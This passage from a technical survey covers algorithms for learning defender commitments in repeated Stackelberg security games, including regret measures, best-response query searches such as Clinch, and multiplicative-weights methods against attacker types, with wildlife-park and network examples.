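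The conflict disappears if the attacker's best response is always the one that hurts the defender most. Chen and colleagues show that Stackelberg regret then can't exceed external regret, so any method that eliminates external regret eliminates both. The game with one guard would meet this condition if the attacker gained 1 at either target, since the coin toss would then be the best commitment. If attackers ignore the allocation, the two measures are identical. Stackelberg regret is the better measure when attackers watch the defender and have a goal other than doing the most damage.

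### What a no-regret guarantee promises

An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret (total regret divided by T) tends to zero as T grows. This guarantee often holds for every sequence of attackers the model allows, so the defender doesn't need to forecast which attackers will come.

However, the benchmark is the best fixed allocation, which may itself perform poorly. Suppose the attacker who prefers A comes in the dry season, the attacker who prefers B comes in the wet season, and the seasons are equally long. No fixed allocation loses less than 1/2 per round on average. A defender who covers A with probability 3/4 in the dry season and B with probability 3/4 in the wet season loses only 1/4 per round, if attackers break ties in the defender's favor. A no-regret algorithm could lose twice as much as this defender indefinitely and still meet its guarantee.

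Xu and colleagues justify the fixed benchmark by noting that an attacker may choose each target without regard to the past, and then no defender could learn the best response for each round. But when the changes depend on conditions that both sides can see, the defender can be held to a stricter benchmark. In *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, Harris, Wu and Balcan (2024) compare the defender with the best rule for choosing an allocation from conditions such as the weather or traffic. Learning is possible if either the attackers or the conditions are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, but not if an adversary controls both. Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, add threat reports and animal migration as examples of such conditions, and allow the conditions to change what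 attackers want.

The guarantee is also of little use over short horizons. Balcan and colleagues prove an upper bound on average regret. With ten targets, three known types and full-information feedback, this bound falls below 1, the maximum payoff in their model, only after about 1,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. Actual regret may be much smaller than the bound.

Average regret can also vanish despite severe early losses. If a park loses one more rhino than necessary in each of the first 50 rounds and none after that, its average regret after 10,000 rounds is 0.005 rhinos. A park that started with only 50 rhinos would have none left after round 50. The model does not account for this depletion because it usually assumes that the targets are worth the same in every round.

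Xu and colleagues saw large early losses in simulations with 100 targets and ten defender resources. Their algorithm was slow to catch up with the benchmark, the best fixed allocation, against an attacker who hit the same targets in every round. That allocation guards those targets from the start, while the algorithm spends many early rounds exploring. With 15 attacks per round, average regret was still about 1.2 after 1,000 rounds, in a game where protecting an attacked target was worth at most 1. A defender with a short horizon should therefore estimate its losses during learning and compare them with its losses under maximin.

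### When attackers respond to earlier rounds

Neither measure accounts for attackers who respond to the defender's past allocations. External regret assumes that a different allocation would have faced the same attacks, and Stackelberg regret assumes that it would have faced the same attackers, each responding only to that round's coverage. A poacher who leaves a valley after a month of heavy patrols violates both assumptions.

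Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that when the attacker adapts, external regret relies on an impossible situation in which the attacker reacts to the defender's real choices while the defender secretly makes others. An algorithm can achieve low regret by provoking the attacker. If some action leads the attacker to inflict the maximum loss whatever the defender does next, repeating that action produces little regret, because every alternative looks just as bad.

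Stackelberg regret can set a standard that the defender can't reach. Suppose the attacker in the game with one guard goes to B whenever A's coverage exceeds 1/2, in order to make the defender keep A lightly guarded. Based on the attacker's payoffs, the defender should get −1/4 by covering A with probability 3/4, but against this attacker it would get −3/4.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which measures how much better the defender would have done by using the other allocation from the start, with the attackers reacting to it throughout. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against attackers with unlimited memory, since such an attacker could punish the defender's first move forever.

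### Choosing a family of methods

A defender unsure how much feedback it will get can use a method designed for weaker feedback and ignore any extra information. It has no equally safe choice if it doesn't know whether attackers watch it, because the best commitment against an attacker who watches can do worse than a coin toss against one who doesn't.

| Feedback | What the defender knows about attackers | Who attacks | Measure of success | Family of methods |
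|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only | Payoffs unknown | One myopic attacker who returns and sees the allocation | Stackelberg regret | Test allocations and search for the best commitment |
| Full-information | List of types and their payoffs | Changing attackers who see the allocation | Stackelberg regret | After each attack, score a finite set of allocations and favour the best |
| Target-only | List of types and their payoffs | Changing attackers who see the allocation | Stackelberg regret | Use some rounds to estimate how often each type comes, then score allocations |
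| Full-information | A finite number of types, payoffs unknown | Random attackers who see the allocation | Stackelberg regret | Learn each type's responses in stages and discard poor allocations |
| Target-only | Several types, payoffs unknown | Changing attackers who see the allocation | Worst-case payoff | Plan for ranges of payoffs or use maximin, and try to identify attackers |
| Visited-target | Nothing | Any attackers who can't see today's placements | External regret | Combine past finds with random exploration |
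| Visited-target, with years of records | Features of the targets, such as animals and distances | Many attackers with similar habits | Accuracy of predictions, then payoff in the field | Predict attacks and plan patrols around the predictions |
| Target-only | Payoffs unknown | One far-sighted attacker who returns and sees the allocation | Stackelberg regret | React slowly to each attack, so that misleading the defender doesn't pay |

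## Learning one persistent attacker's preferences by testing allocations

When one myopic attacker with unknown payoffs returns every round and sees the coverage probabilities, the defender can learn his preferences by trying different allocations and observing which target he attacks. Researchers call each such test a best-response query. Each query takes one round, so they compare methods mainly by how many queries they need.

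Every query also exposes some target to attack. In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) consider learning this way reasonable for routine operations against smugglers but questionable against terrorists.

### A search with two targets

In the game with one guard, let A be worth 2 to the attacker and B worth 1. If the guard covers A with probability p, the attacker expects 2(1 − p) from A and p from B, so he switches from A to B when p rises past 2/3. The defender doesn't know the attacker's values or the switch point, but it knows that more coverage makes a target less attractive, so there is only one switch point. To find it, the defender repeatedly tests the middle of the range where the point must lie and keeps the half consistent with the attacker's choice.

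| Test | Coverage of A | Attacker expects from A and B | Attack on | Switch lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00, 0.50 | A | 1/2 and 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.50, 0.75 | B | 1/2 and 3/4 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 0.75, 0.63 | A | 5/8 and 3/4 |
| 4 | 11/16 | 0.63, 0.69 | B | 5/8 and 11/16 |

Ten tests narrow the range to a width of 1/1024, between 0.666 and 0.667. The defender should settle at the lower end, where the attacker still attacks A and the expected loss is 0.334 per round. At the upper end he attacks B, and the expected loss is 0.667.

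The defender learns from the answers only where the attacker switches. It doesn't learn that A is worth 2 to him, but it can choose its allocation without knowing that.

Over the ten tests, the defender expects to lose 5.33. It would have expected to lose 3.33 if it had known the switch point and 5 if it had tossed a coin each round, so the search makes up its extra loss over coin tossing about two rounds after it ends. Most of the loss above 3.33 comes from the five tests that overshoot and send the attacker to B. A seller looking for the highest price a customer will pay faces a similar problem, because a price slightly too high loses the whole sale. Haghtalab and colleagues note that Kleinberg and Leighton used this imbalance to design a pricing method that does better than halving.

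### Mapping the attacker's responses

With more targets, the defender has to vary several probabilities at once. The allocations that draw an attack on a particular target form a region. When payoffs are linear in coverage, each region has flat sides and is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If two targets share one guard, their regions meet at a single point, and if three targets share it, the boundaries between regions are lines.

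Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, were the first to give an algorithm for this problem. It covers Stackelberg games in general. The defender

1. tests random allocations until every target with a reasonably large region has drawn an attack;
2. starts from the assumption that each region might fill the whole space;
3. tests an allocation where two of these estimates overlap, which rules out at least one of the two targets there;
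4. halves the line between that allocation and one already known to draw an attack on the target just ruled out, until it finds a boundary;
5. makes a few more searches close by to find other points on the same boundary, and computes the rest of it from them;
6. trims the estimates along the boundary and returns to step 3 until no two overlap.

Step 3 handles cases where the line between two known allocations crosses a third target's region, since halving might lead back to a boundary the defender has already found. Once the map is complete, the defender solves the same linear programs it would solve if it knew the payoffs.

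The method has two weaknesses. If a region fills only a thousandth of the space, the defender needs about 3,000 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it. The number of tests also grows with the number of pure allocations, and there are 17 trillion ways to assign ten guards to 100 targets.

### Searching without a map

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia avoid the second weakness by searching the space of coverage probabilities, which has only 100 dimensions in that example. They also avoid mapping the regions. If the defender has an allocation that draws an attack on target i, it can look for a better one in the same region by testing whether each candidate still draws an attack on i.

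For this they use a method by Tauman Kalai and Vempala that needs only yes-or-no answers. It picks a random line through the current allocation and jumps to a random point on the part of the line inside the region, favoring points where the defender's payoff is higher. This preference is weak at first, so the search ranges widely, and it gradually strengthens until the search stays close to the best point. Searching one region takes on the order of n^4.5 queries in a game with n targets.

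The defender still needs a starting allocation in each region. Blum and colleagues find these by leaving a target uncovered, or almost uncovered, until the attacker has attacked it. Suppose the game with one guard has a third target, C, worth 0.5 to the attacker. With nothing covered, he attacks A. The defender then plans as if A were the only target and always guards it, so the attacker goes to B. The defender now plans for both targets, covering A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. The attacker expects 2/3 from attacking either, more than the 0.5 he would get from the unguarded C, so he doesn't attack C.

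The defender can stop there without learning what C is worth. To make the attacker prefer C, the defender would have to cover A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/2, which would take more than one guard. If C were worth 0.8, the attacker would have attacked it, and the defender would have added it to the list and continued.

The full method needs on the order of n^6.5 queries, multiplied by a term for numerical precision. It assumes that no region is extremely small. Without some such assumption, an attacker might choose the one harmless target only under a single exact allocation, which no search could be expected to find. The method is also impractical because it can call for allocations more precise than any ranger team could carry out or any poacher could perceive. To be sure of finding every region that matters, the algorithm rounds its allocations to exact fractions, and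 for ten targets the denominators can be several hundred binary digits long.

*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reduces the number of queries to the order of n³, again multiplied by a precision term. Its method returns to mapping regions but keeps two estimates of each. The outer estimate contains everything the known boundaries allow, and the inner one contains only what the answers to queries have confirmed. A region is fully mapped when the two estimates match.

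In a general Stackelberg game, an undiscovered region can lie at any corner of an outer estimate, so the leader may have to test every corner. Peng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. In their construction, a leader with 40 actions has to rule out about 138 billion possible locations for the region.

In security games, covering one target doesn't change the attacker's payoff at another, so the defender can check target i's outer estimate with one test instead of searching all its corners. The defender takes the allocation in the estimate that covers i most heavily, and removes all coverage from targets that have drawn no attack. This makes i as unattractive as it can be within the estimate and any undiscovered target as attractive as possible. If the attacker still chooses i, the estimate is correct; otherwise, the defender has found a new target.

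This algorithm assumes that an indifferent attacker responds however the algorithm needs. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, object that a leader has no such control over a follower. They also construct a game that meets all of Peng and colleagues' assumptions but makes the algorithm fail. In that game, the algorithm searches by repeatedly halving a line segment that runs from inside a region to a point on that region's own edge, so there is no boundary to find between the two ends.

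Bacchiocchi and colleagues test a point slightly inside each corner instead of the corner itself, where ties would make the answer ambiguous. They also draw random allocations from a grid of limited precision, because a point extremely close to a boundary can require an enormous number of halvings. A finer grid makes failure less likely but each search longer. Their algorithm is for general games, so its worst case is still exponential.

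### Conservative allocations and Clinch

Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the number of queries much further with an algorithm called Clinch. It relies on conservative allocations, which spend coverage only on targets that are best responses for the attacker. In the game with A, B and C worth 2, 1 and 0.5, covering A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 is conservative. The allocation would stop being conservative if some of that coverage moved to C, because the attacker wouldn't attack C anyway.

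The attacker's best payoff, w, fully determines a conservative allocation. Each target worth more than w when uncovered gets just enough coverage to bring it down to w, and every other target gets none. If w = 1, A has coverage 0.5 and no other target has any. If w = 0.8, A has 0.6 and B has 0.2. If w = 2/3, A has 2/3 and B has 1/3, which uses all of the guard's time.

Conservative allocations therefore lie on one path. As w falls, more targets become best responses and those already covered receive more coverage. Both changes help the defender, so its best choice is the lowest w its resources allow. The defender doesn't need to solve a separate problem for each target, and it needs its own payoffs only at the end, to decide which tied target to make slightly more attractive by covering it less.

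All this requires that a resource can cover only some of the targets in its schedule. Otherwise the best commitment may cover targets that the attacker will not attack, as it did for the resource that protected targets in pairs.

The fact makes each answer more informative. If the attacker chooses A when its coverage is 0.25, he expects at least as much from A as he would get under the best allocation. The best allocation must therefore cover A with a probability of at least 0.25. Clinch records this as a lower bound, then tests the centre of all the allocations that remain possible. With one guard and three targets, the search begins like this:

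| Test | Coverage of A, B and C | Attack on | New lower bound | Guard's time still unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | A | A: 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.19, 0.19 | A | A: 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 | B | B: 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.54, 0.25, 0.11 | A | A: 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.62, 0.22, 0.08 | B | B: 0.22 | 0.24 |

Each test assigns a quarter of the guard's remaining time, so sixteen tests leave 0.01 unassigned. With 100 targets, each test assigns 1/101 of what remains, so reaching 0.01 takes about 460 tests. The algorithm then uses binary search at each target to remove unnecessary coverage. It works even if payoffs aren't linear, as long as extra coverage always makes a target less attractive to the attacker and better for the defender.

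Going from 10 to 100 targets multiplies the main term in Blum and colleagues' bound by about 3 million, in Peng and colleagues' by 1,000, and in Clinch's by 10. There is little room for further improvement because, as Haghtalab and colleagues point out, each test reveals only which of n targets the attacker chooses. If the defender can set 100 coverage probabilities independently and wants each to within 1/1000, it needs about 1,000 bits of information. Each test supplies fewer than seven, so the defender needs at least 150 tests. A network team that changed its allocation every hour would finish these in about a week, and rangers who changed theirs once a month would need more than twelve years.

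### When not to test

The algorithms above are designed to find the best allocation in as few rounds as possible, regardless of how much the defender loses to attacks while learning. In *Playing Repeated Stackelberg Games with Unknown Opponents*, Marecki, Tesauro and Segal (2012) instead maximize the defender's total payoff over a fixed number of rounds.

In one example, there are two terminals and two rounds. An attack on terminal 1 is worth 6 to the defender if it is patrolling there and 3 if it isn't. For terminal 2, the values are 1 and −2. The defender knows nothing about the attacker's payoffs and considers either target equally likely. If it patrols terminal 1 first and the attacker goes there, it should patrol there again, for a total of 12. If he goes to terminal 2, it should move there for the second round, for an expected total of 0. Starting at terminal 1 therefore has an expected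 total of 6, compared with 4.5 for starting at terminal 2. After an attack on terminal 1, the defender learns nothing from patrolling there a second time, so an algorithm designed only to learn the attacker's payoffs would try something else and give up a guaranteed 6.

The defender can lose much more by testing when one target is very valuable. In Blum and colleagues' game with the large loss L, covering targets 1 and 2 with probabilities 3/5 and 2/5 identifies the attacker in one round, because only the dangerous type, which values target 1 at 2, attacks target 1. But if L is 1,000, the defender loses 400 on average from that attack. The defender may do best to keep target 1's coverage at the safe level of 2/3 and never find out which type it faces.

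Whether to test depends on the defender's initial beliefs as well as on L. If the defender thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance that the attacker is the dangerous type, even the test with the smallest loss, which keeps the coverage of target 1 just below 2/3, takes about 2,000 rounds to make up for that loss. If the chance is only 1 in 100, it takes about 20 rounds.

Larger games have too many possible sequences of tests to compare by hand, so Marecki and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that became well known through computer Go. The tree has a branch for each allocation the defender might use and each attack that might follow. The program runs many simulated trials, and in each one it

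1. draws an attacker type from the defender's initial probabilities and keeps it for the whole trial;
2. chooses an allocation for the round, favouring those with a high average total payoff in earlier trials but adding a bonus for those it has seldom tried;
3. works out the simulated attacker's best response and follows that branch to the next round;
4. adds a new branch to the tree when it reaches a situation it hasn't seen before, and chooses at random for the remaining rounds;
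5. updates the averages along the path with the trial's total payoff.

The defender then uses the first-round allocation with the highest average. In the game with the loss L, half the trials that start with coverage 3/5 lead to an expected loss of 400. This lowers the average for that allocation, so the search turns to 2/3.

The program never has to calculate how an attack should change the defender's beliefs. It keeps the same attacker type throughout a trial, so a trial reaches the end of a branch only if its type would have made the attacks along that branch. Given enough trials, the search finds the best plan among the allocations it considers. Unlike the earlier algorithms, it needs a probability for each attacker type.

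The method also needs a limited set of allocations. One guard with ten targets has 92,378 possible allocations even if the coverage probabilities must be multiples of a tenth, and each can lead to ten different attacks. Marecki and colleagues solve games of a few dozen rounds at most, and they discard allocations that can't improve the next round's payoff. Suppose there are two targets, and the attacker chose A when A's coverage was 0.5 and B when A's coverage was 0.75. The set of allocations that lead him to attack a given target is convex, so he would attack B again if A's coverage were 0.8, and the defender would lose 0.8. The defender already has an allocation that loses only 0.5, so it can ignore 0.8 if it cares only about the next round. Marecki and colleagues justify the coarse set of allocations partly by arguing that real defenders can carry out probabilities only roughly and attackers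 can observe them only roughly.

### When the answers don't fit

An attacker's limited observation can mislead the defender's search. Suppose the attacker who values A at 2 acts on the previous round's probabilities, and the guard chose between A and B by coin toss before the search began. He attacks A in the first test, as expected. In the second, with coverage of A at 3/4, he attacks A again because he is still responding to the earlier coverage of 1/2. The defender concludes that the switch lies above 3/4 and never tests below it. He attacks B in all eight remaining tests, so the defender settles at 3/4, where it loses 0.75 per round instead of about 0.33.

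A run of identical answers is a sign that the search may have gone wrong. If the switch point is equally likely to be anywhere, a sound search ends with eight identical answers only about once in 128 times. After such a run, the defender should repeat an earlier test, or keep each allocation in force for two rounds and count only the second attack.

Even an attacker who watches the current allocation will see it imprecisely. He would need to observe the guard for about 2,200 days to estimate a coverage of 2/3 at A with a standard error of 0.01. The last few halvings may therefore reflect errors in his estimate more than his payoffs.

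Clinch allows for imperfect responses by setting each lower bound slightly below the coverage it tested. The same tolerance lets a version with delays work against far-sighted attackers. But the proof covers only very small mistakes. With 100 targets and a desired accuracy of 0.01, the attacker can give up at most about three millionths of the payoff range in any choice. Clinch may do well against more careless attackers, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

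The defender needs a different kind of search if the attacker chooses at random but is more likely to pick better targets. The defender learns nothing new by repeating a test on a perfect best-responder, but Peng and colleagues note that repetition can reveal a noisy attacker's payoffs at every target. A common model of such behaviour assumes that the log odds of attacking A rather than B are proportional to the difference in expected payoff. Suppose the defender sees 73 per cent of attacks on A when A's coverage is 1/2, and 38 per cent when it is 3/4. The log odds are about 1 and −0.5, and a straight line between them crosses zero at 2/3, so the defender can estimate the point of indifference without testing it. With 100 attacks at each allocation, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.03. The defender should then choose the allocation that does best against the estimated attack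 probabilities, because this attacker does not switch targets abruptly at the point of indifference.

*Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (Shi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to computer networks. The defender changes how machines appear to an intruder, such as which operating system they seem to run, without changing the machines themselves. If two machines look identical except for one feature, the ratio of attacks on them shows how much the intruder cares about that feature. For m features, m configurations are enough to learn these preferences if the defender observes each one many times. The defender can run these tests on a honeynet, a network of decoys, where attacks do no real damage.

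The method can also tolerate only a few misleading records. With five features, a target error of 10 per cent and every machine receiving at least 5 per cent of attacks, the guarantee allows about one misleading record in 4,000 if the tests are well designed. Even then, the error can reach 30 per cent. A second intruder would easily produce more misleading records than the guarantee allows.

A defender can often tell two attackers from one noisy attacker by repeating tests at several levels of coverage. Suppose two attackers take turns at random, and one switches from target A to target B when coverage of A reaches 1/3, the other when it reaches 2/3. Below 1/3, all attacks are on A, and above 2/3, all are on B. Anywhere in between, about half are on each. With a single noisy attacker, the share of attacks on A falls steadily as coverage of A rises. A halving search would not reveal this difference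 because it tests each allocation only once.

If the defender can identify the attacker after each attack, it can learn each one's preferences separately. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* does this in stages. In each stage, the defender estimates how often each attacker type appears, sets aside the rare ones, and maps the responses of the others with an adapted version of Bacchiocchi and colleagues' method. It uses this map to discard allocations that are clearly worse than the best, then starts the next stage with the remaining allocations and half the margin of error. Total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, but it can grow exponentially with the number of pure allocations, which limits the method to defenders with few possible placements.

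## Learning against a changing sequence of attackers from a known list

A defender may know what every likely attacker wants but not which one will come next. For example, a network team might have records of one group that steals customer data, another that encrypts servers for ransom and a third that only wants computing power, but not know which will break in this week. In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan and colleagues study this problem for a defender who has a list of k attacker types and knows the payoffs of each. In every round, one attacker from the list sees the coverage probabilities and best-responds.

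The attackers can come in any order, including the worst one for the defender, so the defender can't find the best commitment once and keep it, as it could against a single returning attacker. It aims instead for low Stackelberg regret, which means a total payoff close to what the best single allocation would have earned against the same attackers.

### Reducing the choice to a few allocations

Standard learning rules choose from a finite list of options, but the defender has infinitely many possible allocations. It can narrow these to a finite list because it knows how each attacker type would respond.

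Suppose the game with one guard has two types of attacker. Type 1 gains 3 at A and 1 at B, and type 2 gains 1 at either. If the guard covers A with probability p, type 1 switches from A to B when p reaches 3/4, and type 2 switches when p reaches 1/2. These two points divide the allocations into three regions.

| Coverage of A | Type 1 attacks | Type 2 attacks | Expected loss to type 1 | Expected loss to type 2 |
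|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | A | A | 1 − p | 1 − p |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | A | B | 1 − p | p |
| 3/4 to 1 | B | B | p | p |

Within a region, each type always attacks the same target, so the defender's total payoff against any sequence of attackers is linear in p and is highest at one end of the region. The best fixed coverage of A is therefore 0, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, whatever the sequence. Every attack succeeds at 0 and at 1, which leaves only 1/2 and 3/4.

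The choice between these two depends on f, the share of attacks that come from type 1. Coverage of 1/2 loses 1/2 per attack against either type. Coverage of 3/4 loses 1/4 per attack against type 1 and 3/4 against type 2, an average of 3/4 − f/2, so it is better exactly when type 1 makes more than half of the attacks. The average loss from an allocation between the two, such as 5/8, is always between theirs.

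With more targets, the regions are polytopes (shapes with flat sides). Balcan and colleagues overlay the maps for all k types, which divides the space of allocations into smaller polytopes. Inside each of these, the defender knows which target every type would attack. The defender's total payoff is again linear there, so it is highest at a corner, or extreme point. At many corners, attackers are indifferent between targets and may not choose the one the defender prefers, so the defender uses a point just inside the region, such as 0.74 rather than 3/4. If that point is within ε of the corner, the defender loses at most 2ε per round.

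### Choosing among the candidates

The defender now has a finite list of candidate allocations and needs a rule for choosing among them. With full-information feedback, it can use multiplicative weights, a family of methods that keep a score for each option and shrink it whenever the option does badly. In the version that Blum and colleagues describe, the defender

1. gives every candidate a weight of 1;
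2. draws one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and commits to it for the round;
3. learns the attacker's type and works out what each candidate would have lost to that type, on a scale from 0 to 1;
4. multiplies each candidate's weight by 1 − ε × loss, where ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and returns to step 2.

If ε is 0.2 in the example, an attack by type 1 multiplies the weight of coverage 1/2 by 0.90 and the weight of coverage 3/4 by 0.95. An attack by type 2 multiplies them by 0.90 and 0.85. After 100 rounds with 70 attacks by type 1, the defender chooses 3/4 with probability 0.89. If 70 of the attacks had come from type 2, it would choose 1/2 with probability 0.92. The order of the attacks does not affect these weights.

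The total weight of all candidates falls quickly when the defender expects to lose a lot. But it can't fall below the weight of the best candidate, which falls slowly because that candidate has lost little. The defender's expected loss is therefore at most (1 + ε) times the best candidate's loss, plus log(N)/ε, where N is the number of candidates. With the example's two candidates, 500 rounds and ε = 0.037, the defender expects at most 28 more successful attacks than under the best fixed allocation.

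The random draw in step 2 keeps the defender from being predictable. Suppose the defender always used the candidate with the best record so far, and 1/2 when the records were equal. If attackers of types 1 and 2 took turns, the defender would use 1/2 against every attacker of type 1 and 3/4 against every attacker of type 2. Its average loss would be 5/8 per round, compared with a loss of 1/2 per round if it had always used the candidate 1/2.

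A defender who draws one of two allocations at random can lose more than one who commits to their average, because the attackers see the allocation drawn. Suppose the defender covers A with probability 0.60 in half the rounds and 0.88 in the others. Against type 1, the defender loses 0.40 per round at the first allocation and 0.88 at the second, an average of 0.64, compared with 0.26 when always covering A with probability 0.74.

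Balcan and colleagues prove that with n targets, k attacker types and T rounds, the regret of this approach is at most on the order of √(T n² k log nk). The bound still holds if an adversary picks each attacker after seeing the earlier allocations and the current weights, as long as it doesn't know which allocation will be drawn.

### Estimating the mix of types from attacked targets

With target-only feedback, the defender can't carry out step 3 because it doesn't know who attacked. But a candidate's average payoff depends only on how often each attacker type appears, and the defender can estimate those frequencies from the targets attacked.

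In the example, the defender can do so by sometimes covering A with probability 5/8. Type 1 then expects 1.13 from A and 0.63 from B, so he attacks A. Type 2 expects 0.38 from A and 0.63 from B, so he attacks B. If 60 per cent of attacks in these tests fall on A, about 60 per cent of attackers are of type 1. The defender should then lose about 0.45 per attack with coverage of 3/4, which is better than 0.50. Any coverage strictly between 1/2 and 3/4 would separate the types, but 5/8 is farthest from both switch points, so small errors by the attackers are least likely to change which target they choose.

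Suppose a third type gains 1 at A and 3 at B, and switches to B when A's coverage reaches 1/4. One test can't separate three types when there are only two targets, but two tests can. When A's coverage is 5/8, only type 1 attacks A. At 3/8, types 1 and 2 attack A, and type 3 attacks B. If A draws 50 per cent of the attacks in tests at 5/8 and 80 per cent at 3/8, then types 1, 2 and 3 make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of attackers.

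Balcan and colleagues turn this subtraction into a general method. The defender

1. divides the T rounds into blocks and picks k rounds at random in each block for tests;
2. uses a different test allocation in each of those rounds and records whether the attacker chose one particular target;
3. draws its allocation from the current weights in all the other rounds;
4. combines the k answers at the end of the block to estimate the average payoff that each candidate would have had in that block;
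5. updates the weights with these estimates, as if the whole block were one round.

The estimated payoff of a candidate allocation p is

Σ U_d(i, p) × (λ_i1 r_1 + λ_i2 r_2 + … + λ_ik r_k), summed over all targets i

Here r_j is 1 if the target watched in test j was attacked and 0 if it wasn't. The expression in brackets estimates the share of attackers who would choose target i under p. The multipliers λ come from the known payoffs, like the plus and minus signs in the example with three types. The defender can always choose a set of k tests, called a barycentric spanner, for which every multiplier lies between −1 and 1. Without this limit, a multiplier of 50 could turn one chance attack into a large error in the estimate.

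The estimate from one block is still very rough. In the example with two types, each block has only one informative test, so the estimated share of type 1 attackers is either 0% or 100%. But the estimate is right on average, and after 100 blocks with a steady mix, the estimated share has a standard error of about five percentage points.

The tests must come at random times. If rangers always ran them on Mondays, poachers of one type could come on Mondays and those of another type on the other days. For the same reason, the proof requires the order of attackers to be fixed before the game begins.

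Shorter blocks let the defender update its weights more often, but they also use more rounds for tests, in which the defender may do badly. The block length that best balances these effects gives regret of at most order T^(2/3) nk log^(1/3)(nk). This bound grows faster than the square root of T, so over long periods the guarantee is much weaker when the defender doesn't know who attacked.

### The guarantees at park scale

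For example, rangers might protect a park with 25 patrol areas from three types of poacher, changing their allocation every week for 500 weeks (nearly ten years). Payoffs in the model run from −1 to 1, so regret can be at most 2 per round, or 1,000 in total. Ignoring constants, the regret bound is about 2,000 with full-information feedback and about 7,700 with target-only feedback. Both exceed the largest possible regret, so neither rules out any outcome.

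The full-information bound falls below the largest possible regret after about 2,000 rounds. The target-only bound does so after about 230,000 rounds, which is 4,400 years of weekly patrols, or 26 years for a network team that changes its allocation every hour. For 500 rounds, the formula gives about 2,600 blocks, more than the number of rounds, so the rangers couldn't run the algorithm as written.

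Actual regret may be much lower than these upper limits, and the limits can also be improved. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Learning in Auctions*, give an algorithm whose full-information bound doesn't depend on the number of targets. It follows the best record so far, as the predictable defender did, but first adds some imaginary attackers to the record. In each round, the defender

1. tosses a biased coin for each type until it lands heads, and adds one imaginary attacker of that type for every tails;
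2. computes the best commitment against the real and imaginary attackers together, and uses it;
3. learns the type of the new attacker, adds him to the real record and discards the imaginary ones.

For three types and 500 rounds, the coin should land heads about 8 per cent of the time, which adds about 12 imaginary attackers of each type. Adding more would make the defender harder to predict but would also distort its record of the real attackers. With the best balance between these effects, regret is at most 2√(kT) when payoffs run from 0 to 1. On the park's scale of −1 to 1, this bound is about 155 out of a possible 1,000, including all constants. Xu and colleagues also use random perturbations in FPL-UE, their algorithm for visited-target feedback.

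### The cost of computation

Daskalakis and Syrgkanis assume that the defender can quickly compute the best commitment against a known mix of attacker types. One method solves a linear program for each combination of the types' best responses. With 25 targets and interchangeable guards, this requires 15,625 programs for three types and about 95 trillion for ten.

The multiplicative weights method has a similar difficulty because it keeps a weight for every corner. Balcan and colleagues' upper limit on the number of corners is about 10^192 for the park with three types, if its schedules are as complicated as possible. The regret bound stays moderate because it depends on the logarithm of this number, but no computer could store that many weights. Balcan and colleagues set computation aside, arguing that lack of information is the main obstacle, and note that even the best commitment against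 one known type can be NP-hard to compute.

Changing the learning rule doesn't avoid this problem in general. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis prove that if the best choice against a known mix is hard even to approximate, then no efficient algorithm can have low regret, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. The reason is that one could run an efficient low-regret algorithm against attackers drawn at random from the mix and use its average payoff to estimate the best achievable payoff. Small or well-structured games can still be solved in practice, and any faster solver for them also speeds up the algorithm with imaginary attackers.

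### Attackers missing from the list

All these guarantees weaken as the list of types grows, and Balcan and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. In their game with one guard and three targets, the range of coverage that sends every attacker to the harmless target halves each round, so it is 1/1024 wide after ten rounds. The construction needs new types every round, and their number doubles each time, so a 20-round game uses about two million types. With so many types, the full-information bound exceeds the largest possible regret, so this result is consistent with the positive ones.

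Real poachers couldn't perceive such small differences in coverage. If they can't distinguish coverage levels less than one percentage point apart, the ranges stop shrinking after six or seven rounds. A more likely problem is that a short list leaves out an attacker.

Suppose the defender's list contains types 1 and 2, but every attacker is of a third type, who gains 1 at A and 3 at B. When the defender tests him by covering A with probability 5/8, he attacks B, so the defender concludes that he is type 2 and settles on covering A with probability 1/2. It then loses 0.50 per round, which is what it expects against type 2, so it has no reason to suspect that its list is incomplete. Covering A with probability 0.26 would have reduced the loss to 0.26.

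The defender can check its list by occasionally using an allocation for which every listed type would attack the same target. At 3/8, types 1 and 2 both attack A, so an attack on B shows that the attacker has payoffs that aren't on the list or isn't best-responding. With full-information feedback, the defender can check in every round by comparing the identified attacker's target with the one his listed payoffs predict.

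### Learning from every round

The block method learns about the attackers only from its test rounds and ignores which targets are attacked in the others. Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2023) give a method that avoids this waste in *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion*. They mainly study a sender who chooses what information to reveal to people with unknown aims, but their method also applies to repeated Stackelberg games.

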